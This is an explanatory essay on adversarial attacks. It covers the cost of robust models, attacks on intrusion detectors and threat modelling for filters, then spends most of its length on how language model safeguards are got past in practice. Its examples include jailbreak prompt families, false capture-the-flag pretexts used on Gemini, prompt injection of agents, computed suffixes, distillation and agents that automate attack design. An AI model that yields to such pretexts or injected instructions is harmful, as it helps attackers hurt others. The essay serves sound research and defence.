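| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | An attack costs 10 times as much | An attack costs 100 times as much |
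|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 0.94 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 points | 0.095 points | 0.94 points |

Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, but they accept that the costs of ordinary errors and attacks can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The recommendation therefore depends on how common and how costly attacks are, and Raff and colleagues set those values by their own judgment.

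The formula is also easy to misapply, because p should include only attacks that the robust model can resist. Most spam contained tricks aimed at filters, but training a filter to resist tiny perturbations may do nothing against a news story pasted into the message. If nearly all attackers use simple evasion, p can be close to zero even for a system under constant attack.

Raff and colleagues suggest cheaper measures. A company can require a credit card to sign up, add hand-written rules that are hard to evade, or retrain regularly so that an attack soon stops working. It can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions, which helps estimate p. Some of these measures inconvenience honest users.

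They do recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into many customers' products. They also expect that as a company closes its other security gaps, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore advise most companies to put off robustness but keep it in their long-term plans.

### A smaller intrusion detector

Choosing a model that is harder to attack from the start takes even fewer resources. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) applies this idea to network intrusion detection. Its two researchers tested about 2,200 neural network configurations, varying the number of layers, the number of input features and the activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input).

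Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool. Using fewer features also helped, up to a point, because an attacker had fewer values to adjust. The researchers settled on a network with one hidden layer, 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. The strongest attacks, with ε at 0.5, fooled it less than 30% of the time. Two deeper networks with all 123 features and the same activation function did worse despite adversarial training, and were fooled more than 50% and 60% of the time. The small network also trained faster and still classified ordinary traffic almost perfectly.

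The comparison changed several things at once. The researchers didn't report adversarial training for the small network, so we don't know whether it would have made that network better still. They used one dataset and three closely related gradient attacks, and didn't test the blind changes that they consider most practical in this field.

In their explanation of ReLU's advantage, a neuron that outputs zero also has zero slope, so it gives the attacker's search no direction. This effect, called gradient masking, can stop a search from finding a harmful change that still exists. An adaptive attacker could build a surrogate with a smoother activation function, compute the change there and try it on the original. Until someone tests this, the result is good evidence that extra features can make a detector easier to attack, but weak evidence that the small network is secure.

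### What a worst-case test covers

Researchers who assume the strongest attacker reply that nobody knows who will attack next, so a defence should be ready for anyone. This reasoning holds for assumptions about what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the model's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so a model that withstands attackers with the weights also withstands those without them.

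Worst-case testing covers real attackers' actions only if the test permits every change they might make. If no change of up to ε fools a model, then no attacker can succeed with a change that small, however they found it. But the result doesn't cover larger changes, such as pasted text, stickers and missing logos.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the handwritten-digit model of Mądry and colleagues. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken that model by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer's team left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone but changed the rest of the background freely. A person could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The team then drew a line across each image at a random angle, without using knowledge of the model. Half the time, they found an error within about six queries. Mądry and colleagues hadn't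 designed their model for such changes, so the experiment doesn't contradict their result, but it shows how little that result covers.

A test may miss the worst attack even among the permitted changes, because the search is approximate. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. One warning sign is a model that appears to do better against a stronger attacker. Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy under white-box attack and 40% under black-box attack. The white-box attacker could have used the black-box method, so the white-box test must have missed successful attacks.

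### Preparing for tricks nobody has tried

Testing defences against tricks that attackers already use avoids some of these problems. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam detector that other researchers built to cope with misspelled words, because spammers were already using them. But attackers can change their methods. In the 2022 phishing contest, detectors prepared for the previous year's winning trick missed new ones.

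Examples of known tricks are much less useful if attackers can study each new version of a filter before choosing a method. A filter that retrains every few minutes may do well with such examples, but a model that stays on users' computers for a year needs to withstand new tricks.

Gilmer and colleagues propose keeping whole families of changes out of the training data, then testing on them to get some idea of how a model copes with unfamiliar tricks. For example, a developer might train an image filter on blurred and noisy pictures, then test it on rotated pictures and pictures with stickers. They warn that this won't be enough against an intelligent adversary, since random changes tend to harm models less than calculated ones. A developer who expects both unfamiliar tricks and calculated changes therefore needs to test for each.

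### If the model leaks

Companies could save effort by assuming that attackers will never see their models. In the discussion with reviewers that Apruzzese and colleagues published with their paper, one reviewer accepted defences designed for attackers who can only send queries, but objected to defences "that only work because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing". Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that a defence against fully informed attackers would be better, but thought it unfair to reject a paper for assuming that attackers have limited knowledge if that is the likely case. In their talk, they added that attackers with limited knowledge are more common in reality.

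But an attacker's knowledge can change suddenly. Raff and colleagues note that a break-in can give an attacker the model and its data, and that a company that ships a model to its users has to expect some of them to reverse-engineer it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all. Query limits can change too, and Grosse and colleagues advise against basing security assessments on settings a company can easily change.

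Researchers can report two results for each defence, one with the model secret and one after it leaks. A defence that stops 90% of attacks while the model is secret and none after a leak may still be useful to a company that can replace the model within days. It would be a poor choice for a company whose model runs on millions of devices that are rarely updated.

### Reasons other than security

Small perturbations are also worth studying for what they reveal about models. Szegedy and colleagues described them while investigating how neural networks work, with no security problem in mind. A tiny change to a picture of a cat shouldn't alter the correct answer, so researchers can test a model on millions of slightly changed pictures without having people label each one. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, a co-author of their paper, and his earlier collaborators had intended the standard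 problem as a toy problem whose solution might also work on other problems. By 2018 the best solutions didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. Raff and colleagues still consider the research important because it addresses what models learn and why, but they don't expect it to make deployed systems safer by itself.

This defence works only for papers that present their results as science. Gilmer and colleagues found many papers that promised security without describing a system or an attacker.

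In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Google researcher Carlini proposed a way to connect the two aims. He judged work on attacks by whether it offered new ideas, attacked a real system and used a realistic threat model. He argued that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Someone attacking a content filter, for example, can send only a limited number of queries and doesn't know the network's design or how the system preprocesses images. Carlini expected these obstacles to expose the limits of existing methods and lead to new research problems. He also wanted researchers to defend real systems, and said he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about learning something new from it.

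### A threat model for one filter

Suppose a forum wants to test a filter meant to block pornographic advertisements like those on Tieba. The forum's threat model might state the following.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep an advertisement online for at least an hour |
| Starting point | Any picture the advertiser chooses |
| Permitted changes | Any that leave the contact details readable and the picture attractive to customers |
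| Knowledge | The forum's rules and public image models, but not the forum's own model or how it prepares pictures |
| Feedback | Whether a picture is still online after ten minutes, but not which check removed it |
| Cost | $1 per account, which the forum bans after two rejected pictures |
| Gain | $5 for each picture that stays online for an hour |
| Defender's response | Weekly retraining |
| After a leak | Full knowledge of the model until the next retraining |

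With these figures, the forum can compare what attacks cost. Each rejected picture costs the advertiser 50 cents. If the filter rejects half of all blurred pictures, an advertiser who blurs them by hand loses one for each that gets through, or 50 cents per success. Suppose the advertiser instead uses a free program to search for a perturbation, and the search uses up 400 rejected pictures, or $200 in accounts. Even if the perturbation then works on every picture, the advertiser has to post 400 pictures before it becomes cheaper than blurring. The forum should therefore test whether one perturbation works on hundreds of different pictures and still works after a week, since one that fails either test isn't worth the advertiser's money.

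The forum would also have to revise the threat model as the filter improves. If the filter rejected nine out of ten blurred pictures, each successful picture blurred by hand would cost $4.50, and the optimized attack would become cheaper after only 45 pictures.

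## How have people got past the safeguards of language models in practice?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were sharing jailbreaks for it within weeks. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and often add separate filters that check prompts and answers. Someone who wants a forbidden answer has to get past these safeguards, much as a spammer has to get past a filter. They can also give the model a reason to help, which would be pointless with a spam filter.

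### Jailbreaks on public forums

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources included three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord and three prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and nearly always agreed with one another. But Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, judged the collection's labels inaccurate and redid them by hand before using the data.

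Shen and colleagues sorted similarly worded jailbreak prompts into 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts. Six of the larger groups show the range of approaches.

| Group | What the prompts do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Give the model a new character who has no rules |
| Advanced | Tell the model to disregard earlier instructions and claim that it is in a special mode for developers |
| Virtualization | Set the request inside an invented world |
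| Opposite | Ask for two characters, one of whom always contradicts the other |
| Exception | Claim that the usual ethical rules don't apply to this conversation |
| Narrative | Ask for the answer in the form of a story |

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked, and people wrote new variants of the successful ones. In effect, many people were jointly probing ChatGPT by trial and error.

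Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. But from September 2023, the websites supplied about three-quarters or more of each month's new jailbreaks. One group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit from Discord, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, where OpenAI might notice. A public collection will therefore miss some of the prompts that people most wanted to keep secret.

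The researchers then tested 55 of the prompts on six models, using 390 questions that OpenAI's rules covered. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the most effective one. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But the update's effect depended on exact wording. Changing 5% of the words in the most effective prompts, much as image spammers had made small changes to get past exact matching, raised the success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%.

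Piet and colleagues studied how quickly jailbreaks changed, using 3,900 examples from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own classifications, with no new human labels, cut the overall share it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because general-purpose jailbreaks, which people can combine with any harmful request, changed slowly. Many spammers had also kept using old tricks. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and many of the examples reflected votes on a website, not how often people used each prompt.

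Jailbreaks may also be less elaborate than people expect. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed about 104,000 conversations sampled from a set of 2.2 million, some of which came from the hacker conference DEF CON. Jailbreak attempts differed little from ordinary conversations on 12 measures, such as length, vocabulary and predictability. The largest difference was in length, and even there a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from an ordinary conversation only about 60% of the time.

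Creo and colleagues concluded that users were "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. However, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's text as toxic, and as a success if it rated the model's reply as toxic too. An insulting question counted as a jailbreak attempt, while a polite request with a false explanation counted as normal. The study therefore provides little evidence about polite deception, which became the most prominent method in reports of malicious use.

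### From public prompts to false pretexts

Forum posts show what people shared, but not what criminals or spies did with it. A company that runs a model can read users' prompts and sometimes link an account to a known group. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group released *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report on how such groups had used its Gemini model. According to the security company Anvilogic, the report found that attackers used basic measures or public jailbreak prompts instead of writing their own, and that these attempts failed. Fortune (2025) describes a group that tried several public prompts to get code for overwhelming a website with traffic. TechTarget reported that Google also saw no "original or persistent" attempts at prompt attacks.

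By November 2025, some attackers were tailoring their requests to get past safeguards, and at least one had succeeded. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group with links to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini refused, but gave useful information when the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security specialists break into practice systems. The group then used the same pretext for requests about phishing and attacking particular software.

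This was a very simple form of query probing. The group learned from one refusal and made one change, which gave it a method it could reuse. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them.

Gemini also refused requests from TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, which then tried other pretexts, such as claiming to be a student with a final project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. While asking Gemini for help with a script, the group revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the group's operations.

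Attackers used similar pretexts in 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool while it looked for weaknesses in specific American targets. In May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described another group that told Gemini to act as an expert auditor and examine the software of internet routers, which Google called a simple technique. By September, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident response company Mandiant, had described invented personas as the first step in several groups' searches for software flaws.

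Other attackers made requests that needed no excuse. HONESTCUE, a malicious program that Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini for code that downloads and runs another program. Plenty of legitimate software does this, and Google considers the request unlikely to look malicious out of context. The harmful part is the other program, which arrives later from somewhere else. Image spammers had done something similar when they cut their pictures into pieces.

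The May report says that attackers had not yet found a breakthrough way to bypass the core security of the most advanced models. The contest case is consistent with this, because a pretext can get a few useful answers without disabling a model's safeguards in general. But the case does mean that Google's word "unsuccessful" in January 2025 shouldn't be taken as permanently true.

The prompts that Google quotes from these groups are in ordinary language. None contains a computed suffix, which is a string that an attacker finds with a search procedure and adds to a request to stop the model refusing. One North Korean group, APT45, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts, but to analyze known software flaws and test ways to exploit them, not to search for a jailbreak. These cases include no confirmed malicious use of a computed prompt, but Google publishes only selected examples, so they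 can't rule it out. Piet and colleagues left computed jailbreaks out of their data because they considered them less common, expensive and dependent on expertise. Those reasons are plausible, but the omission means their data can't show how rare computed jailbreaks are.

### More accounts

A provider that recognizes a malicious user can close the account, so attackers need a supply of new ones. Google's May 2026 report describes software that registers accounts automatically, passes CAPTCHAs and text-message checks, and cancels the subscription once it has access. Another program pools several accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Spreading requests across them can make the pattern of misuse harder for any single provider to see.

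Some attackers steal access to models instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during the year. A stolen AI account mainly gives the attacker computing that someone else pays for and a name that isn't their own, unlike the hijacked accounts on Tieba and Weibo, which looked trustworthy to other users.

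### Copying a model through its answers

Google's February 2026 report also describes attempts to copy Gemini through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Distillation is a standard technique, but Google's terms forbid using Gemini as the teacher without permission. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts on many subjects, mostly to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. To make it reveal the full reasoning, the prompts included an instruction about the language the reasoning should be in. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the full reasoning.

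By September, according to Mitchell, the largest campaigns had grown to more than 100 million prompts and covered images, audio and video as well as text. The people behind them used proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide where the prompts came from. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint in a memo to the US Congress, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods.

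These campaigns resemble the copying of Proofpoint's spam filter, but their aim wasn't evasion. Google attributes the copying of Gemini to companies and researchers who wanted a cheaper model of their own. It also says it saw no state-backed group attack its models directly in 2025. A copy could help someone search for jailbreaks offline, but Google reports no such use.

The word "attack" is also Google's. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero, and calls its view of copying as intellectual property theft a loaded position. Google is well placed to count the prompts, but it has an interest in the legal and commercial dispute over whether each campaign was theft.

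### A contest label in the attack traffic

Evidence of false pretexts has also come from outside the model providers. In *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026), the cloud security company Sysdig describes attacks that it traced to jailbroken coding assistants without seeing the prompts.

In early June 2026, someone at one internet address used known flaws to attack five applications within 18 hours. In several of these attacks, the user agent, a short label that programs usually send to identify themselves to websites, combined "CTF" (capture the flag) with the application's name and the flaw's catalogue number. "CTF" also appeared in the passwords of six accounts the attacker created. Sysdig then found similar traces from other addresses, including an access key labelled as a contest test and a cloud session labelled as a scan. In all, it linked ten addresses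 to the pattern.

Clark argues that the attackers told a coding assistant they needed the code for a contest or for research on a particular flaw. The assistant then used words from the request to name things throughout the program, and the attackers ran it without changing the names. A person writing the same program would have no reason to name the flaw in a label, or to invent a contest-themed name for a session that would appear only in the victim's records.

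This is good evidence that a language model wrote the programs and that the prompts contained contest language, but weaker evidence that the model would have refused without the pretext. The ten addresses also may not represent ten attackers who each found the same trick. Two addresses sent exactly the same labels, some with the same unusual abbreviations in the same order. Clark thinks separate operators most likely wrote similar prompts, but acknowledges that they could have worked together or used the same tool. A shared tool explains the identical wording at least as well, because a model seldom gives two people exactly the same text.

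The labels make the attacks easy to block, because legitimate programs almost never put a flaw's catalogue number in their user agent and a simple rule can flag any request that has one. But an attacker who reads about the rule can remove the label just as easily. These labels may disappear even sooner than the numeric letter codes in Hotmail's spam did.

Sysdig also saw a different attacker use false authority on a victim's AI agent, a model that can use software tools. The attacker presented a harmful command as a security check by the system's owner. No one had to compute the wording, because researchers had already published a version that worked in a public warning about the flaw. The attacker kept the official tone and replaced the researchers' harmless test with a command to take control of the machine.

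### Persuasion in place of misspelling

A false pretext changes the apparent purpose of a request but leaves the request itself visible, whereas misspelling a word, as in "pi11s", or blurring a picture hides the forbidden content from a filter. The closest older parallels to a false pretext are therefore the forged sender address and the hijacked account, which made a message look as if it came from someone with a good reason to send it.

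This makes retraining harder. Honest people rarely write "pi11s", but real students, contestants and security researchers ask the same questions as the attackers who pose as them. If 99 of every 100 people who mention a contest are taking part in one, a model that refuses all 100 turns away 99 honest users to stop one attacker. Google says it has strengthened Gemini against the pretexts it found, but doesn't report how many honest requests the changes affect.

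Someone who jailbreaks a model also needs an answer that works. A prompt that gets the model to play a lawless character may produce a confident but useless reply, so Shen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the reply answered the question. Useless replies are less of a problem for an attacker who poses as a contestant, because a real contestant would ask for the same working code that the attack requires.

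Attackers still use older tricks when a language model does the filtering. In 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP put text in the comments of malicious code to make AI security scanners fail or skip the file, Mitchell reports, much as spammers once used HTML comments. Google had already found a similar program, FRUITSHELL, in real attacks in 2025. Like the news stories in TrickBot, the text has no effect on what the malware does, but the attackers wrote it as instructions for a model to follow.

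Attackers have also used language models to disguise malware. LONGSTREAM, malware aimed at Ukrainian organizations, contains a lot of irrelevant code, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting. Google believes the attackers used a language model to write this code so that the program would look harmless. PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental when Google found it, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize it. One version was meant to do this every hour. Both tricks resemble the random pixels in image spam, but use a model to make the program look harmless or different.

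### What a provider can't see

Google's reports draw on Gemini's records, investigations of break-ins and malware that its analysts collect. Only the records show how a model responded to a pretext, and they cover only Gemini. In May 2026, Google described criminals who had planned to use a previously unknown software flaw to get around two-factor authentication. The style of their code, including a made-up severity score, convinced Google that an AI model had helped them. But Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, so it couldn't say what the criminals had asked it or whether any model had first refused.

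Even on its own service, a provider has to recognize an attacker before it can count one. Google found the contest case in a group it was able to identify. An unknown criminal who used the same pretext on the first attempt would have triggered no refusal and looked like any other contestant. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent known state-backed groups and people who made mistakes. We can't use them to estimate what share of malicious requests succeed, or to judge whether attackers improved between January and November 2025 as much as Google's two reports suggest.

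Attackers can also avoid a provider's safeguards by choosing another model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run these models on their own computer and retrain them to stop refusing. Some of these models rarely refused even before retraining. Dolly, which Databricks released in 2023, answered 85.7% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without any jailbreak. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack system, found by Google on an exposed server, that was connected to several leading commercial models as well as local ones. If one model refused a request, the operator of such a system could send it to another, which may be easier than finding a better pretext.

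In 2025, the Russian state-backed group APT28 attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that requested commands from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to collect information about a computer and copy its documents. The requests read like routine administration and contained no jailbreak. Google could study them because they were written into the malware, which sent them to a public hosting service. If an attacker runs the model privately and deploys only the finished code, investigators have no prompts to find.

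## Do optimized attacks matter more against language models than against earlier filters?

The prompts that Google found in malicious use were in ordinary language, but researchers have been able to compute jailbreaks since 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used gradients to find suffixes that stopped open-weight models from refusing harmful requests, then showed that the same suffixes often worked on closed models. Anyone could download an open-weight language model to use as a surrogate, whereas an attacker who wanted to do this to a commercial spam filter had to build a surrogate first.

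### Suffixes that worked on other models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. The search minimizes this loss:

loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

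The gradient is less informative for text than for images, because a pixel can be made 1% brighter but a token can only be replaced with a different token. The program therefore uses the gradient only to pick out promising swaps. It tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 in all, for a suffix of 20 tokens.

To find suffixes that worked generally, they ran the search on up to four open-weight models at once, with 25 harmful requests. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 requests.

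| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column is the relevant one for an attacker who can try again after a refusal. The PaLM-2 rates are inflated because the team counted an attack as successful if any of eight answers complied. The rates for OpenAI's models may be high because the developers of Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

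Even in this study, guesswork added a lot to the attack's success. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, keeping the computed suffix. GPT-3.5 then answered nearly all of them.

### What became of transfer

Computed strings have since transferred much less well to leading models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. They computed strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tried the successful ones on seven other models. The strings worked in 25% to 36% of runs on a larger Qwen model, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

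We can't credit the whole drop since 2023 to better safeguards, because the tests also differed. Getting an agent to send an email is a different task from getting a chatbot to answer a question, and Hofer and colleagues computed their strings on one small model, while Zou and colleagues used several. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the causes of transfer in models' internal activations. Grosse and colleagues found that many practitioners adapt models from other developers, so transfer within a model family is still a practical risk.

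Hofer and colleagues also compared the gradient search with a gradient-free method, in which one language model writes the hidden instructions, another rates how close the target came to following them, and the first revises the best attempts. They tested both methods on Qwen3-4B with the same 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The gradient search succeeded in at most 24.1% of runs and the gradient-free method in up to 45.2%, although only the gradient search had access to the target's weights.

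The gradient may have contributed little. In two of the four simulated workplaces, the team replaced the gradient-chosen swaps with random ones. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random swaps, compared with about 25% with gradient-chosen ones. The gain came from testing many candidates and keeping the best. But the team tested only one gradient method, on a limited computing budget, and better gradient methods exist.

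GPT-5 resisted both methods much better. The language-model search succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but it worked at least once on 30% of the 80 combinations. The 4.7% figure is more relevant to an attacker who has one chance, and the 30% figure to an attacker who can run several searches.

### People against programs

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

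Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on its user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but a program that used a language model to revise its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the 12 defences. The gradient attacks succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a language model trained to write attacks. They call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other methods.

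The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote text to insert into an agent's data and could watch how the agent reacted. Together they beat every challenge. The team also ran the automated search on a subset of the challenges, and it beat 69% of them.

This comparison favours people because one success by anyone was enough. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of beating a challenge, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one of them did. The result is strong evidence that a motivated crowd finds flaws that a program misses, but it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. The program, however, had better information than people did against defences that use a separate detector, because it received the detector's confidence score.

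Another contest shows how much individuals differ. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyzed a ten-day event that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 217 active players, 98% solved the first challenge, often by simple means, but only 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. The 98% is high partly because players counted as active only if they had solved at least one challenge. Of the 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first one. The event had no automated competitor, but it suggests that a test by a few ordinary users would miss flaws that experts find.

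### Can anyone still jailbreak the leading models?

The most serious jailbreaks are universal ones, which an attacker can reuse for most harmful requests on a subject. Anthropic tried to prevent these with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check its chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak for the prototype. Participants found one in a later version during about 3,700 hours of public testing.

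An automated search then found others. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by the UK AI Security Institute that used only whether the system flagged each query, without gradients or scores. In November 2025 it found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for the one that checks GPT-5's inputs. Like other searches without gradients, it falls between simple evasion and a strictly optimized attack. The team also relied on a simple jailbreak, found by hand, to get past the chatbots' own refusals.

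The broadest recent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations of them, plus 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. The table gives results for four companies' flagship models in mid-July 2026.

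| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't adapted the combinations to any particular model, so this was skilled guesswork, much like a spammer's knowledge of which words make an email look legitimate. The random method was also guesswork, but a program did it in bulk.

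Finding no successful jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of techniques is encouraging for the two strongest models, but up to about 0.3% of combinations could still work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so that could mean 300,000 or more working jailbreaks. The test also left out searches that adapt to the target's responses, such as the institute's, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that testers had succeeded against every leading model they tried, though doing so had become much harder.

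Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, and so less useful to an attacker. But they cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study of 28 jailbreaks, mostly by experienced testers, as evidence that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

### Why words are easier to guess than pixels

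Nasr and colleagues point out that research on images had led people to expect gradient-based attacks to work better than human attackers. Simple gradient-based programs broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could, because nobody can look at a photograph and work out which thousands of tiny pixel changes will make a network misclassify it.

People can use what they know about persuasion against a chatbot. They can invent a reason for a request, read the refusal and change the story. They also learn more from a refusal that mentions safety or missing permission than from a spam filter that doesn't respond. A false pretext may work on several models because they have all learned what the words mean, whereas an optimized string may depend on details of one model's weights.

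Another language model can now do this guessing automatically, and more capable models do it better. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini to write instructions meant to work across many tasks, the success rate against Qwen3-4B rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. Spammers could automate random changes to an image or test a list of words, but a person had to think of any new kind of trick.

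Spammers also faced many different filters that they couldn't inspect. Attackers on language models can inspect open-weight models, which resemble closed ones because developers use similar designs and training text, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Attackers can practise on these models for free, even if the exact strings they find no longer transfer well to closed ones.

### From $20,000 to $200

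In the earlier cost example, an optimized attack that cost $20,000 to set up became cheaper per success than a simple trick only after 128,000 attempts. If AI agents cut the set-up cost to $800 or less, the optimized attack would be cheaper at every volume. With a set-up cost of $200, for example, each success over 1,000 attempts would cost 26 cents, compared with $1.20 for the trick.

This depends on the trick succeeding only 5% of the time. A good pretext may work far more often than a misspelling. If the trick worked half the time, it would remain cheaper than even a $200 optimized attack for up to 20,000 attempts. AI agents could also improve the trick, so cheaper search doesn't necessarily lead attackers to use gradients.

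The best evidence that agents can take over the set-up work comes from *Claudini* (2026), which gave an AI agent 33 published attack methods and had it repeatedly write a new one, test it and study the results. The target was an open-weight OpenAI model designed to filter harmful text. After 100 rounds, the agent's best method got 32 of 40 new harmful requests past the filter, compared with 19 for the best published method. In a second test, methods the agent had developed on other models succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method, tuned by a conventional program, succeeded 82% of the time.

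The agent mostly recombined published ideas, and it did much worse when it started with only one of the methods. Its attacks also require the target's weights. The experiment therefore suggests that agents can do much of the skilled work of adapting known attacks, but it doesn't give the cost in dollars or show that agents can break a closed model this way. Running the finished attack takes little computing. Each attack on the filter had a budget of 3 × 10^17 operations, or about 17 minutes on a chip that performs 3 × 10^14 a second.

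Other studies from 2026 do give prices.

| Search | Target | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Constitutional Classifiers | $330 for 660,000 queries |
| Davies and colleagues | GPT-5's input classifier | $210 for 800,000 queries |
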